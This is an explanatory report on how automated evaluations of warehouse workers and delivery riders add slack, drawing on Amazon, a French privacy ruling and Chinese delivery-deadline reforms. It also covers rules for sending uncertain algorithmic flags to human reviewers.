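Amazon introduced the first form of slack in 2021, when it began averaging time off task over a longer period. Warehouse employees had complained that the metric placed an unsafe burden on them (Insurance Journal, 2021). Clark said the change would focus managers' conversations on cases with "true operational issues to resolve". According to a newsletter reposted by the blog rbogart (2021), the change meant that Amazon could no longer fire someone for "one bad day". The newsletter also reported that the change followed journalists' questions about Amazon's policies, though the company said it had been reconsidering the policy for months.

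Under Amazon's daily rule at JFK8, a worker with a clean record would lose her job after one day with 120 minutes off task. If Amazon averaged over five days and she had no time off task on the other four, her average would be 24 minutes, too low for even a first warning. Averaging would do much less for a worker who lost 35 minutes every day to a badly placed workstation. Her average would still be 35 minutes, so she would reach her third incident in the third week instead of on the third day.

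We don't know how much Amazon's workers gained in practice. Clark's message omits the length of the new period, whether the thresholds changed with it, and how many warnings the old rule had produced by mistake. Without that last figure, there is no baseline for judging the new rule's results. The announcement is good evidence that a large employer thought its daily figure too noisy, but not that the longer average fixed the problem.

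### The French ruling on warehouse indicators

The French dispute over Amazon's idle-time indicator was part of a larger privacy case. In December 2023 the regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million, partly because of three indicators that the company drew from workers' scanners. As CNIL describes them, the first recorded an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The second was the ten-minute idle-time indicator, and the third, called "latency", covered interruptions of one to ten minutes.

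Amazon said it tracked very fast scanning because it suggested that a worker wasn't checking items properly, and idle time because it pointed to supply chain problems the company needed to investigate, according to Silicon UK. The regulator accepted that Amazon's business might need a scanner system, but objected that workers might have to justify any interruption, however short.

The Conseil d'État, which heard Amazon's appeal, overruled the regulator on all three indicators. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1/2026* (2026), the court held that the indicators didn't go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required and didn't excessively harm workers' privacy or working conditions. PPC Land reports that, besides the ten-minute tolerance, it counted in Amazon's favour that the idle-time indicator applied only to four "direct tasks" and not to legally required breaks.

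Accounts of the latency indicator differ. PPC Land's report of the ruling says it covers only the time immediately before and after scheduled breaks, whereas the regulator described it as covering interruptions in general. Under the court's description, neither inactivity indicator would record a nine-minute pause in the middle of a shift, but under the regulator's, the latency indicator would. The ten-minute tolerance would then be much less generous than it looks.

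The court agreed with the regulator, CNIL, that Amazon had no good reason to keep every indicator for 31 days regardless of purpose, and set the fine at €15 million. CNIL had suggested that weekly statistics for each employee would be enough to assess performance and identify training needs. Averaging is compatible with keeping only weekly statistics, because a four-week average requires four weekly totals, not a record of every pause.

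Deleting the detailed records can hurt a worker, though, if they contain the proof that a conveyor had stopped. One compromise would be to delete the records for weeks that raise no concern, and keep those behind a flag until the worker has had time to contest it. The French decisions don't settle whether that would be lawful. They also don't cover how often the indicators were wrong, since the case was about whether Amazon could collect and keep the data at all.

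### Objections to slack

Managers may worry that slack shelters poor work, and a guard band does shelter workers who are slightly below the standard. In the example, the weekly rule flags a worker at 95 in 73 percent of checks, while the four-week rule with the guard band does so in only 35 percent. The guard band hardly shelters very poor work, since the four-week rule would still flag a worker at 80 more than 99.9 percent of the time. Averaging without a guard band instead raises the chance of flagging the worker at 95 from 73 to 89 percent, though after a longer wait.

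That reply rests on arithmetic, not on results from workplaces. An employer that uses a guard band will also keep some people who produce a little less than it asked for. Galbraith acknowledged the same drawback of slack in organisations generally. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how many good workers the employer would otherwise punish, which in the workforce of 1,000 would be about 150 at each check.

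A second worry is that workers will use up whatever allowance they have, especially if it is fixed, visible and renewable. A worker who knows that gaps under five minutes don't count can take several. JFK8's managers evidently expected workers to respond to the rules, since the aim of the audits in Amazon's guidelines is that workers "will own their own time to be within standard".

A guard band is harder to exploit, because it covers variation that the worker can't fully control. Someone who deliberately slowed down to 93.4 units an hour would fall below the limit in half of all checks. To keep that risk to 5 percent per check, he would have to work at a true rate of 100, the target. Even then, he would have a 49 percent chance of at least one flag in a year of 13 checks. The protection is weaker if he can see his running average. After three weeks averaging 100, he needs only 74 in the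 fourth week to stay above the limit.

Neither Amazon's announcement nor the accounts of the French case contain data on whether workers behave this way, but an employer could find out from its own records. If workers are using up the allowance, an unusual number of results should fall just within the limit, such as pauses of four minutes and 50 seconds, and the cluster should move when the limit does. A general fall in output after the employer adds slack would be weaker evidence, because demand or staffing might have changed at the same time. Some use of the allowance may also be harmless or even desirable, for example if workers stop running back from the toilet.

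The hardest objection to answer is that managers will raise the target to recover the slack they gave. Economists call the tendency to raise a target once people meet it the ratchet effect. If the warehouse keeps its guard band but raises the target from 100 to 107, the threshold for action rises from 93.4 to 100.4. The worker at 104 then has a 19 percent chance of being flagged at each check, which is higher than the 16 percent she faced with a four-week average and no guard band. Her flags would also no longer count as false, because she would be below the official standard.

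No formula for the guard band can prevent this, because the employer chooses T. But the employer can make the two decisions separately, setting T from what trained workers achieve in normal conditions and calculating the guard band from the measurement error, and can require a stated reason for changing either. It can also publish the share of workers below the limit for action, so that others can see when a stricter target raises it. Amazon's announcement did not allow outsiders to check this, because it disclosed neither the averaging period nor the thresholds. For delivery riders, the equivalent of the target is a deadline, and platforms in China have loosened their deadlines publicly enough for others to examine what followed.

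## What happened when Chinese delivery platforms loosened their deadlines?

Food delivery platforms in China use algorithms to set a deadline for every order and evaluate riders partly on whether they meet it. Since 2020 the platforms have loosened these deadlines in several ways, such as adding a fixed number of minutes or stopping the clock at red lights. This is probably the fullest real-world example of slack in an automated evaluation of workers. The typical false flag is a late mark for a delay the rider couldn't control, such as a slow kitchen or a locked gate.

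The pressure for change began with an investigation that the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. The newsletter Pekingnology reprints extracts in English in *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation*. They show that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders who missed a deadline risked bad reviews, pay cuts and dismissal, and many broke traffic laws to keep up. One rider in Shanghai rode against the traffic on almost every order, which he thought saved him five minutes an order. Another estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every rule.

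An algorithm that learns from past deliveries can turn such shortcuts into the standard. If riders save five minutes by riding the wrong way, the algorithm can shorten the next deadline to match, creating a ratchet effect without a manager raising the target.

*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that the two largest platforms responded the day after publication. Meituan gave riders an eight-minute buffer of "flexible time". Its rival Ele.me, since rebranded as Taobao Instant Commerce, let customers choose to "wait five minutes more". This extra time depended on customers' goodwill, and critics complained that the company had passed the burden of reform to its users. Neither measure changed how the algorithm set deadlines, so a later cut in estimated delivery times could cancel the extra minutes.

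### The strictest algorithm and the longest estimate

In July 2021, seven government bodies led by the market regulator issued guidelines on the treatment of delivery riders. Under the Chinese text, which Pekingnology reproduces, platforms are not to make the "strictest algorithm" (最严算法) an assessment requirement. They should instead use methods such as 算法取中 to set factors such as the number of orders, and "appropriately" relax delivery time limits. Pekingnology translates 算法取中 as "algorithm selection", but Sheehan and Du's "moderate algorithm" is closer, because 取中 means taking the middle.

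The instruction doesn't specify the middle of what. Taken literally, it would give riders little protection. If a platform set each deadline at the median of past delivery times, about half of similar deliveries would be late, and the past times would include those of riders who ran red lights.

By its own account, Meituan was more generous than that. In September it disclosed what goes into the four estimates from which it takes the longest, as Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) reports:

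deadline = max(model estimate, city time, segment time, distance time).

The model estimate is a machine-learning prediction based on the order's details and local supply and demand. Meituan calls the other three "protection times". The city time reflects local geography and traffic, the segment time is the total of how long each step usually takes, and the distance time depends mainly on how far the rider has to go. If the four come to 31, 34, 38 and 33 minutes, the rider gets the longest, 38 minutes.

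How much slack this creates depends on how far the estimates differ. Suppose each is right on average, with a standard error of five minutes. If the errors are independent, the longest estimate gives riders an average of about five minutes more than they need. It is too short only when all four are too short, which happens in one delivery in 16, compared with one in two for a single estimate. But the errors can't be fully independent, since none of the algorithms can foresee a broken lift. If all four were always wrong by the same amount, choosing the longest would add no slack.

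Meituan also said it was working on extra time for abnormal conditions, such as holiday surges, extreme weather and restaurant delays. According to Sheehan and Du, Ele.me said in its entry in the government's new register of algorithms that it would not use the minimum delivery time and that riders could request more time in difficult conditions.

Riders' accounts suggest that platforms did add time to deadlines, but not for every order a delay affected. In interviews for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), riders described deadlines of about 30 minutes that grew longer in bad weather or when they carried many orders. Riders could also report a slow restaurant and get more time for that order, but not for the others they were carrying. A rider who waited ten minutes for one of three meals would deliver all three ten minutes later but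 get extra time for only one.

Some places later set minimum delivery times. A 2023 industry code in Shanghai requires platforms to allow at least 30 minutes for trips of up to three kilometres and 45 minutes for those between three and five. The city's market regulator, 上海市市场监督管理局, describes the code in *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply to a local legislator, and adds that no Chinese law sets exact delivery times. A national standard from December 2025 recommends that platforms assume riders average no more than 15 kilometres an hour. It isn't binding, but Cheng (2025) reports in *New rules for food delivery sector* that the major platforms promised to apply it.

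Shanghai's 30 minutes for a three-kilometre delivery isn't obviously generous. At 15 kilometres an hour, the trip takes 12 minutes, which leaves 18 for cooking, pickup and handover. *Renwu*'s figure for the same distance in 2018 was 38 minutes, although that was the longest time allowed and Shanghai's is the shortest.

### Points in place of fines

The next changes were to the penalties for lateness. In December 2024 Meituan promised to replace fines for late deliveries with a points system by the end of 2025. TechNode reports that the company had already done so in 80 cities for its "Meituan Express" riders. For its crowdsourced riders, it started with a trial in Quanzhou. TMTPost's *Meituan to Fully Eliminate Overtime Penalties for Delivery Riders* (2025) reports that these riders gain points for on-time deliveries and lose them for late ones, and that the trial had reached 22 cities by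 August 2025.

Other platforms followed. JD.com, an online retailer that entered food delivery in 2025, began a trial in 25 cities that October. According to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* (2025), the company takes points off a rider's "service score" in proportion to the delay. Wang (2025) reports in *Food delivery platforms to abolish late-delivery fines* that Ele.me also tested point deductions.

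Accounts from 2026 disagree about whether platforms still penalise lateness. *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026), in the state-owned China Daily, says that late-delivery penalties ended early that year. *外卖骑手“红灯停表”全国多城落地，杭州呢？* (黄, 2026) likewise says that the exemption from lateness fines is fully in place. But in the same month, August, Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) stated that late riders "incur a penalty". In 华龙网's *等红灯时间不纳入配送计时有用吗？* (2026), a rider in Hangzhou said that being late cost him money and affected which orders he received.

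Most of the disagreement comes from treating fines and points as the same thing. The platforms announced an end to cash fines but replaced them with point deductions, which continue. Sixth Tone reports that under new rules from August 2026, an order delayed in the kitchen won't affect a rider's service score, an exemption that would be unnecessary if lateness no longer counted.

Riders can still lose money under a points system. The Shanghai regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) explains in *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026), another reply to a legislator, that platforms have moved from simple fines to composite ratings. At Meituan, the safety score has the most influence on which orders a rider gets. It combines traffic violations and accidents with measures of service, and riders with low scores may receive fewer orders or have to attend training. The letter doesn't specify how much lateness counts toward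 that score.

The Hangzhou rider's claim that he loses money directly conflicts with this. The article gives him a pseudonym and doesn't name his platform, so his case may be an exception or a sign that some fines survive. A JD.com rider in Beijing said in 北京日报's *红灯停表”让守规矩的骑手不再“吃亏* (2026) that the platform excuses orders up to seven minutes late. That implies some penalty for later orders, but he didn't specify whether it is a fine or a loss of points. In May 2026, the national internet regulator still listed "excessive delivery penalties" among the problems it wanted to address, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). Cash fines have officially ended at Meituan, but they may survive elsewhere in the industry.

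Points are mostly an improvement for a rider wrongly marked late, because he no longer loses money immediately and can make up for the mark with punctual deliveries. But points can also make the mistake harder to notice. A rider can trace a fine to a particular order and dispute it, but he may never learn that he got fewer orders one evening because his score had dropped.

### Giving riders a say

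The platforms also gave riders more formal ways to object. *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers* (Li, 2025) describes an agreement that Ele.me signed with representatives of Shanghai's couriers in April 2025. It covers pricing, order allocation, delivery time estimates and route planning. A national agreement followed that September. In March 2026 the official trade union federation, the labour ministry and two business federations issued guidance on negotiating such rules, which repeats the phrase 算法取中.

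In the subtitle of its 2023 report, *中国外卖行业研究报告*, the independent labour group China Labour Bulletin accuses the official unions of empty formality and describes policy as struggling to keep up with the platforms' violations. That is a reason for caution about these agreements, but the report predates them, so it can't settle whether they are any better.

Consultation produced at least one change, though slowly. Riders on a Meituan forum asked in 2022 whether the company could add time for red lights, according to 紫牛新闻's *美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办， “红灯停表”上线20天，闯红灯率显著下降* (2026). The company added the feature four years later.

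Meituan announced in August 2025 that it would use AI in its complaint channels to resolve individual complaints more efficiently. Sixth Tone's report on the announcement does not include an overturn rate. Faster answers would help riders with false late marks only if Meituan also corrected the marks.

### Stopping the clock at red lights

The most precise form of slack began on 31 July 2026 at 1,100 junctions in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai. 李 and 杨 (2026), in *关注新就业群体丨“不用再闯了”，“红灯停表”让骑手守法不必超时*, report that when a rider stops at a red light, the app shows a countdown to green and records how long he waits. When he finishes the order, the platform extends the order's deadline by the same amount.

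To do this, the platform combines live signal data from the traffic police with the rider's location, direction and route. It also adds the waiting time to every other order the rider is carrying, which avoids the gap that riders described in 2022. 央视新闻's *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, follows a Suzhou rider named Chen Dan. She waited 2 minutes and 9 seconds at lights during one order, and the system had added four minutes to her next order by the time she delivered it.

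The old estimates already included the average time riders spend at red lights, whereas the new clock measures each rider's actual wait. Suppose an estimate includes two minutes for red lights and a rider waits for five. Under the old system he was three minutes short. Under the new one his deadline moves by five minutes. If the original two minutes are still in the estimate, he has two minutes to spare. If Meituan removes them, he gets back exactly the time he lost. Riders as a group would then gain no extra time, but a rider who met an unusual number of red lights would no longer run short of time because of them.

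Meituan seems to have left unchanged the arrival time that customers see. Yang Chenguang, its project manager for Beijing, says in *骑手不需再为等灯延时买单* (韩, 2026) that the clock changes only the time on which the platform assesses a rider. A rider whom Meituan counts as on time can therefore still arrive later than the customer expected, and the customer may complain. Meituan is considering showing customers when their rider is waiting at a light. Sixth Tone reports, by contrast, that under the measures the three platforms announced in August, the customer's estimate will also adjust in real time.

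The system doesn't detect every wait at a red light. Unless a rider has the app's navigation on, it can't be sure which light applies to him. If the straight-ahead light is red and the left-turn light is green, a rider who pauses and then turns left may or may not have been waiting. But many experienced riders know their routes by heart and leave navigation off, so they get no extra time. Meituan has also admitted that satellite positions drift among tall buildings, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸外送平台試辦等紅燈不計時 減少交通違規*.

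Traffic data also can't account for a slow kitchen, a full lift or a security guard who won't open the gate. IT之家's *美团“红灯停表”近期将在杭州落地，骑手配送计时可跟着红灯暂停* reports that Meituan plans to bring the red-light pause to Hangzhou and to test devices there that show riders whether a restaurant has really finished an order. If Meituan also used these devices to extend deadlines, they could account for kitchen delays as the signal data did for delays at junctions.

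### Did riders become safer?

The available figures come from the first weeks of the Suzhou pilot:

| Measure | Change after launch | Source of the figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders running red lights, urban Suzhou | −27.5% | Traffic police | An equal period before launch |
| Accidents involving riders, urban Suzhou | −12.4% | Traffic police | An equal period before launch |
| Riders running red lights, one Meituan station | −20.9% | Station manager | The previous month |

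The fall in accidents is probably too large to be chance alone. The police counted more than 6,800 accidents involving riders citywide in the first half of 2026, or about 1,130 a month. A 12.4 percent fall from that level would be about 140 accidents, roughly three times the typical random difference between two months if accidents are independent. The urban area had fewer accidents than the whole city, so the case against chance is weaker there.

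Even if the fall was real, the clock may not have caused it. There was no control group, and the weather, the number of orders and police enforcement could all have changed between July and August. The police could have used their own records to compare the two districts where the clock started with districts that didn't yet have it. A similar fall in the other districts would point to another cause.

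Suzhou also introduced several measures together. According to 星岛头条's *安全第一︱苏州骑手「等红灯」不计配送时间 全国首创八月试行* (2026), its plan included a compulsory rest reminder after four hours of continuous work, a forced log-off after 12, and rewards for riders with no traffic violations in a month. Some riders had already faced forced log-offs. By May 2026, Meituan had logged one rider off more than 200 times in little over a year, according to 姜 and 甘 (2026), in *防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？*. But a rider who stopped running red lights in August could have been responding to the rewards as much as to the exclusion of red-light waits from delivery time.

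Ending fines may not have been enough. 聯合新聞網's *減輕外送員壓力 蘇州試點等紅燈計入預計送達時間* summarises an article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, which acknowledged that many riders still jumped red lights after earlier reforms, including the end of deductions for lateness. The newspaper was promoting the new clock, so it had a reason to stress the limits of those reforms. The claim is still plausible because riders earn more when they complete more orders. Teng Lei, who has ten years' experience at the Meituan station, said he used to run red lights partly to fit in more orders. He now does it much less because waiting at a red light extends the deadline for all five or six orders he is carrying.

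All these figures concern safety. To find out whether the looser deadlines made the evaluation more accurate, Meituan would have to compare what share of late marks were undeserved before and after the change. The reports from Suzhou and Beijing don't include that comparison, or even the overall share of orders that arrived on time.

### Earnings and workload

There is less evidence on earnings. Meituan told 韩 that some riders had taken more orders since the clock began and that most customers had noticed no difference, but it gave no numbers. A price war complicates comparisons over a longer period. JD.com entered a market in which Meituan had a 64 percent share and Ele.me 33 percent, and offered coupons to customers (NLI Research Institute, 2025). Many riders moved from Meituan to Taobao at the height of the price war that summer, then returned in the autumn as both platforms cut their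 subsidies for riders (智通財經, 2025). Changes in a rider's income between 2024 and 2026 may be due more to those subsidies than to any change in deadlines.

Most of the riders quoted about the red-light clock are pleased with it, but they aren't a random sample. Chen Dan, who appears in both the state broadcaster's report and 紫牛新闻's, is her station's model of safe riding. Li Xincang leads a team of more than 110 riders and had already praised Meituan's reforms to China Daily in May. In September he told Beijing Daily that the clock had gained him seven or eight minutes by early afternoon and that he no longer had to run up stairs.

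The riders in Hangzhou were more divided when they spoke to reporters, before the clock was introduced in their city. One expected to feel less tense at red lights. Another, Chen Jie, predicted that riders who now carry four orders would use the extra time to carry six or seven and be as rushed as before. A third thought the real problem was the number of orders the system requires riders to complete, not a few dozen seconds at a light.

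This is the ratchet effect again, but through the workload instead of the deadline. If an extra order takes six minutes, it uses up more than the four minutes Chen Dan gained. A limit on simultaneous orders could prevent this, and Li Xincang said in May that Meituan had cut his maximum from 12 to six or seven. But that limit would still allow the increase Chen Jie fears.

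## Which cases should go to a person before the system acts?

Slack can't absorb every error, so someone has to look into the remaining cases, preferably before a penalty takes effect. Because reviewers have limited time, an employer that uses deferral needs a rule for choosing which cases they see.

The usual starting point is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern recognition systems. It compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of checking for one. If p is the chance that a flag is wrong, C the cost of a wrong sanction and R the cost of a review, the employer should refer the case when

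p × C > R.

Suppose a review costs $25 (R) and a wrong suspension costs $2,000 (C), including the harm to the worker. If reviewers catch every error, the employer should refer every flag with more than a 1.25 percent chance of being wrong, which is R ÷ C. If they catch only a share d of errors, the threshold rises to R ÷ (d × C), or 2.1 percent when d is 60 percent.

The cost of a review can differ from case to case, as it does in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If reviewers catch every mistake, a dispute that takes $200 of interviews and camera footage to settle is worth referring only when the chance of error is above 10 percent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the employer only needs to know whether the chance of error is above or below the limit for that case, so a $25 review is worthwhile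 whether the chance is 5 percent or 50.

Each further cut in errors takes more reviews than the last. Among flags with a 50 percent chance of error, two reviews uncover one mistake on average. At 1.25 percent, it takes 80 reviews, which cost $2,000, as much as the wrong suspension they prevent. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the general result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and referrals equals the limit, meaning the chance of error above which a case goes to a person.

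### Can the employer trust the confidence figures?

Chow's rule depends on p being accurate. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 10 percent of the flags given a 10 percent chance of error are wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says these probabilities are impossible to know exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate limit for each possible verdict.

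An employer can check calibration by grouping past flags by the model's estimated chance of error and having people investigate a random sample from each group without seeing the estimates. If 8 of 100 flags with an estimated 2 percent chance of error turn out to be wrong, the model is overconfident. Very low error rates are hard to confirm this way. To be 95 percent confident that a group's error rate is below 1.25 percent, the employer would have to investigate about 240 flags and find no mistakes.

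A common measure of a language model's confidence is how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, had small Qwen models answer each question 20 times. On medical multiple-choice questions, unanimous answers were right only 79 percent of the time for one model and 68 percent for another. Agreement predicted accuracy much better on school mathematics, so an employer has to check how well it does so on its own evaluations.

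Conformal prediction is a way to set the limit without relying on the model's probabilities being accurate. The employer takes n past cases whose right answers it knows, and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes as its cut-off the one in position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the error rate it will tolerate. With 199 cases and α at 5 percent, that is the 190th score. For a new worker, the employer scores both possible verdicts, "meets the standard" and "falls below it", and keeps any whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If exactly one verdict remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise a person decides. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the right verdict will remain at least 95 percent of the time.

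That guarantee covers all workers together, so most of the system's flags can still be wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 workers, the software classified about 95 percent correctly, yet 64 percent of its flags were wrong. An employer can run the procedure separately on workers who meet the standard, which limits the share of them whom the system wrongly flags. But for nine in ten flags to be right, that limit would have to be 0.3 percent, as calculated earlier.

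### Matching cases to reviewers

A case that is difficult for the software may be just as difficult for a person, so methods known as learning to defer estimate how likely each is to err. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a system passes each case to whoever is most likely to decide it correctly. A dispute about a broken scanner should go to a reviewer with access to the maintenance log, but a reviewer with no more information than the software may add nothing.

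Alves and colleagues built a system with three parts. A classifier estimates the right verdict, a second model estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, and an assigner distributes the cases to minimise the total cost of errors within each reviewer's workload limit. In tests on fraud alerts with nine simulated analysts, the system cut the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. The researchers trained the parts separately because a classifier that learns only from the cases it keeps will do badly on the rest when a reviewer is off sick.

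The best reviewer can't take every case. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that the best policy subtracts a "shadow price" from each reviewer's expected accuracy and gives the case to the reviewer with the highest result. The scarcer a reviewer's time, the higher the shadow price. Suppose Ana decides 95 percent of scanner disputes and 90 percent of absence disputes correctly, while Ben decides 85 and 88 percent correctly. Ana is better at both, but if her time has a shadow price of five points and Ben's has none, she gets the scanner disputes (90 against 85) and he gets the absence disputes (88 against 85).

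A reviewer's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. The paper's method checks whether a reviewer's recent decisions were correct and sends fewer cases to one who is getting worse. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that accuracy rises as a reviewer warms up and then falls with each further case, and it sets upper and lower limits on workload. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang and Montreuil, 2026) allows for reviewers who are available only on certain shifts.

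Mou's and Zhang's teams both tested their methods on simulated reviewers. Tracking a real reviewer's record would be harder, because someone has to establish whether each decision was right, which may take months. A daily limit on cases per reviewer is cruder but doesn't need this data.

The mix of cases can also affect reviewers' accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people each sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. They classified 72 percent of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the galaxies were smooth, but only 62 percent when nine-tenths were. This is probably because people expect a more even mix and start to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. A reviewer who sees almost only false flags might likewise start to uphold some of them. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may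 be uneven.

### Uncertainty that falls unevenly

Referring uncertain cases to a person usually makes the software more accurate on the cases it keeps, but some groups benefit much less than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five collections of images and text. In one, the software judged whether one sentence followed from another. When it kept only the half of the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a collection of photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell.

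The cause is confident mistakes. One of the five collections consisted of chest X-rays, some showing fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a tube. Software can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid, and then confidently miss patients who haven't been treated yet. In a warehouse, software that has learned to classify long gaps as idling might make an equally confident mistake about a worker who needs frequent medical breaks, and Chow's rule would then not send her case to a person.

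Jones and colleagues found that this problem shrank when they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any cases were referred to a person. Their method requires knowing who belongs to which group, and an employer may not have that information.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that models tend to be less certain about groups with little data, so members of those groups more often end up in slower human review. They analyse systems that hide uncertain predictions from the reviewer, and recommend showing them with a warning instead. Their argument is mainly legal, and they acknowledge that this approach may not improve decisions. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about small subgroups and proposes referring cases only when the evidence rules out every consistent verdict.

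Referral rates need not differ between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined software that predicts how pupils will answer mathematics questions. The software abstained on about 20 percent of cases, and the rate stayed between 19 and 22 percent whatever the pupils' gender. It rose with age, from 15–18 percent in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29 percent in years 9 to 11, which the paper attributes to harder questions. A difference in referral rates is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove unfairness.

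How much a referral harms a worker depends on what happens while she waits. If she is suspended without pay, the review itself is a penalty. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people they would prefer not to serve, and an employer could leave an unwanted worker's case in the queue in the same way. The employer should compare groups by how often it refers their cases, how long they wait, and how many of the sanctions it imposes on them without review are wrong.

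### How many reviewers does this take?

If the 755 flags in the earlier example arrive every month and each review takes 30 minutes, the reviews take about 378 hours a month. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for reviews, three reviewers have 360 hours and fall behind by about 35 cases a month. Four reviewers can keep up, using about 79 percent of their 480 hours.

The other 21 percent may look like waste, but it is what keeps the queue short. When cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula for a single reviewer is

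average wait = S × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ),

where S is the average review time and ρ is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use. With 30-minute reviews, it gives these waits in working hours:

| Capacity in use | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 hours |
| 79% | 1.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 9.5 hours |
| 99% | 49.5 hours |

Waits grow steeply as reviewers near capacity because a reviewer can't save an idle hour on Monday for a rush on Thursday. Only spare capacity after the rush can clear the backlog, and a reviewer at 95 percent of capacity has half as much to spare as one at 90 percent. Waits are shorter when four reviewers share one queue, since a case waits only if all four are busy. Even then, the average wait rises from about 20 minutes at 79 percent of capacity to 2.2 hours at 95 percent.

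None of this applies if the software issues the whole month's flags on one day. Four reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews would then need almost 16 working days to clear them. Evaluating a twentieth of the workforce each working day would avoid most of that delay. If flags arrive less regularly, an employer can simulate the queue. Facebook did this for content moderation in *QUEST* (2021), which treats cases like incoming calls and reviewers like call-centre agents.

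Slack can also shorten the queue. If a wider guard band halved the 485 false flags without losing any correct ones, about 512 flags would remain, and three reviewers could handle them at 71 percent of capacity. In practice, the employer would also miss a few more workers who fall below the standard.

A fixed limit such as 1.25 percent takes no account of the queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, show that fixed limits can work poorly when the number of cases or reviewers fluctuates. Saketos and colleagues add the cost of congestion to Chow's rule, so that the system refers a case only when

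p × C > R + K,

where K is the expected cost of the extra waiting that the referral causes. If K is $35, the limit in the example rises from 1.25 to 3 percent.

Reviewing fewer cases when reviewers are busy makes sense for a chatbot answering routine questions, but it is troubling for suspensions. A worker whose flag has a 2 percent chance of being wrong would get a review in a quiet week and an automatic suspension in a busy one. In the model that Saketos and colleagues use, the system has to accept the software's answer when the queue is full. An employer can instead require a person to review every sanction before it takes effect, so that a shortage of reviewers only delays the sanction.

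### Reviewing every severe consequence

For suspensions and dismissals, the employer could drop the confidence limit and have a person review every case. This adds little work in the example. Only 270 of the 755 flags are correct, so a group in which at most 1.25 percent are wrong can contain no more than 273 flags. Even if the employer kept the limit, it would have to send at least 482 flags to a person, however good its confidence figures were.

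Skipping the other 273 reviews would save $6,825 a month. If the confidence figures are right and the error rate in this group is 1.25 percent, it would also lead to three or four wrong suspensions a month, which would cost about as much as the employer saves. But if the true error rate is 5 percent, there would be about 14 wrong suspensions, costing $27,300. Reviewers who caught 60 percent of them would prevent $16,380 of that, more than twice the cost of the reviews. An employer needs about 240 investigated flags without a mistake to confirm the 1.25 percent figure, so relying on it to save $6,825 seems unwise.

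Reviewing every severe case also protects against the high-confidence mistakes that Jones and colleagues found, because referral no longer depends on the software's confidence level. This works only if reviewers examine the cases properly.

If 100 of the 755 flags would lead to suspension, reviewing them all takes 50 hours a month, less than half of one reviewer's time. The employer can still use Chow's rule for milder consequences. If an unnecessary conversation does $20 of harm, a $25 review is never worth the money, even for a flag that is certainly wrong, so the manager can have the conversation and find out whether the flag was right.

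### Checking unflagged workers at random

Any rule that sends only some cases to reviewers leaves the employer with little information about the others. Saketos and colleagues point out that if early results make the software look more reliable than it is on some type of case, the system can stop referring such cases and never get the answers that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore assumes low reliability until enough reviews show otherwise. Lykouris and Weng reserve a separate queue, which holds one post at a time, for posts whose review would most improve later decisions.

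A simpler remedy is for reviewers to randomly audit workers the system didn't flag and sanctions it imposed without review. The sample has to be random because managers who choose whom to audit tend to find problems where they already expect them.

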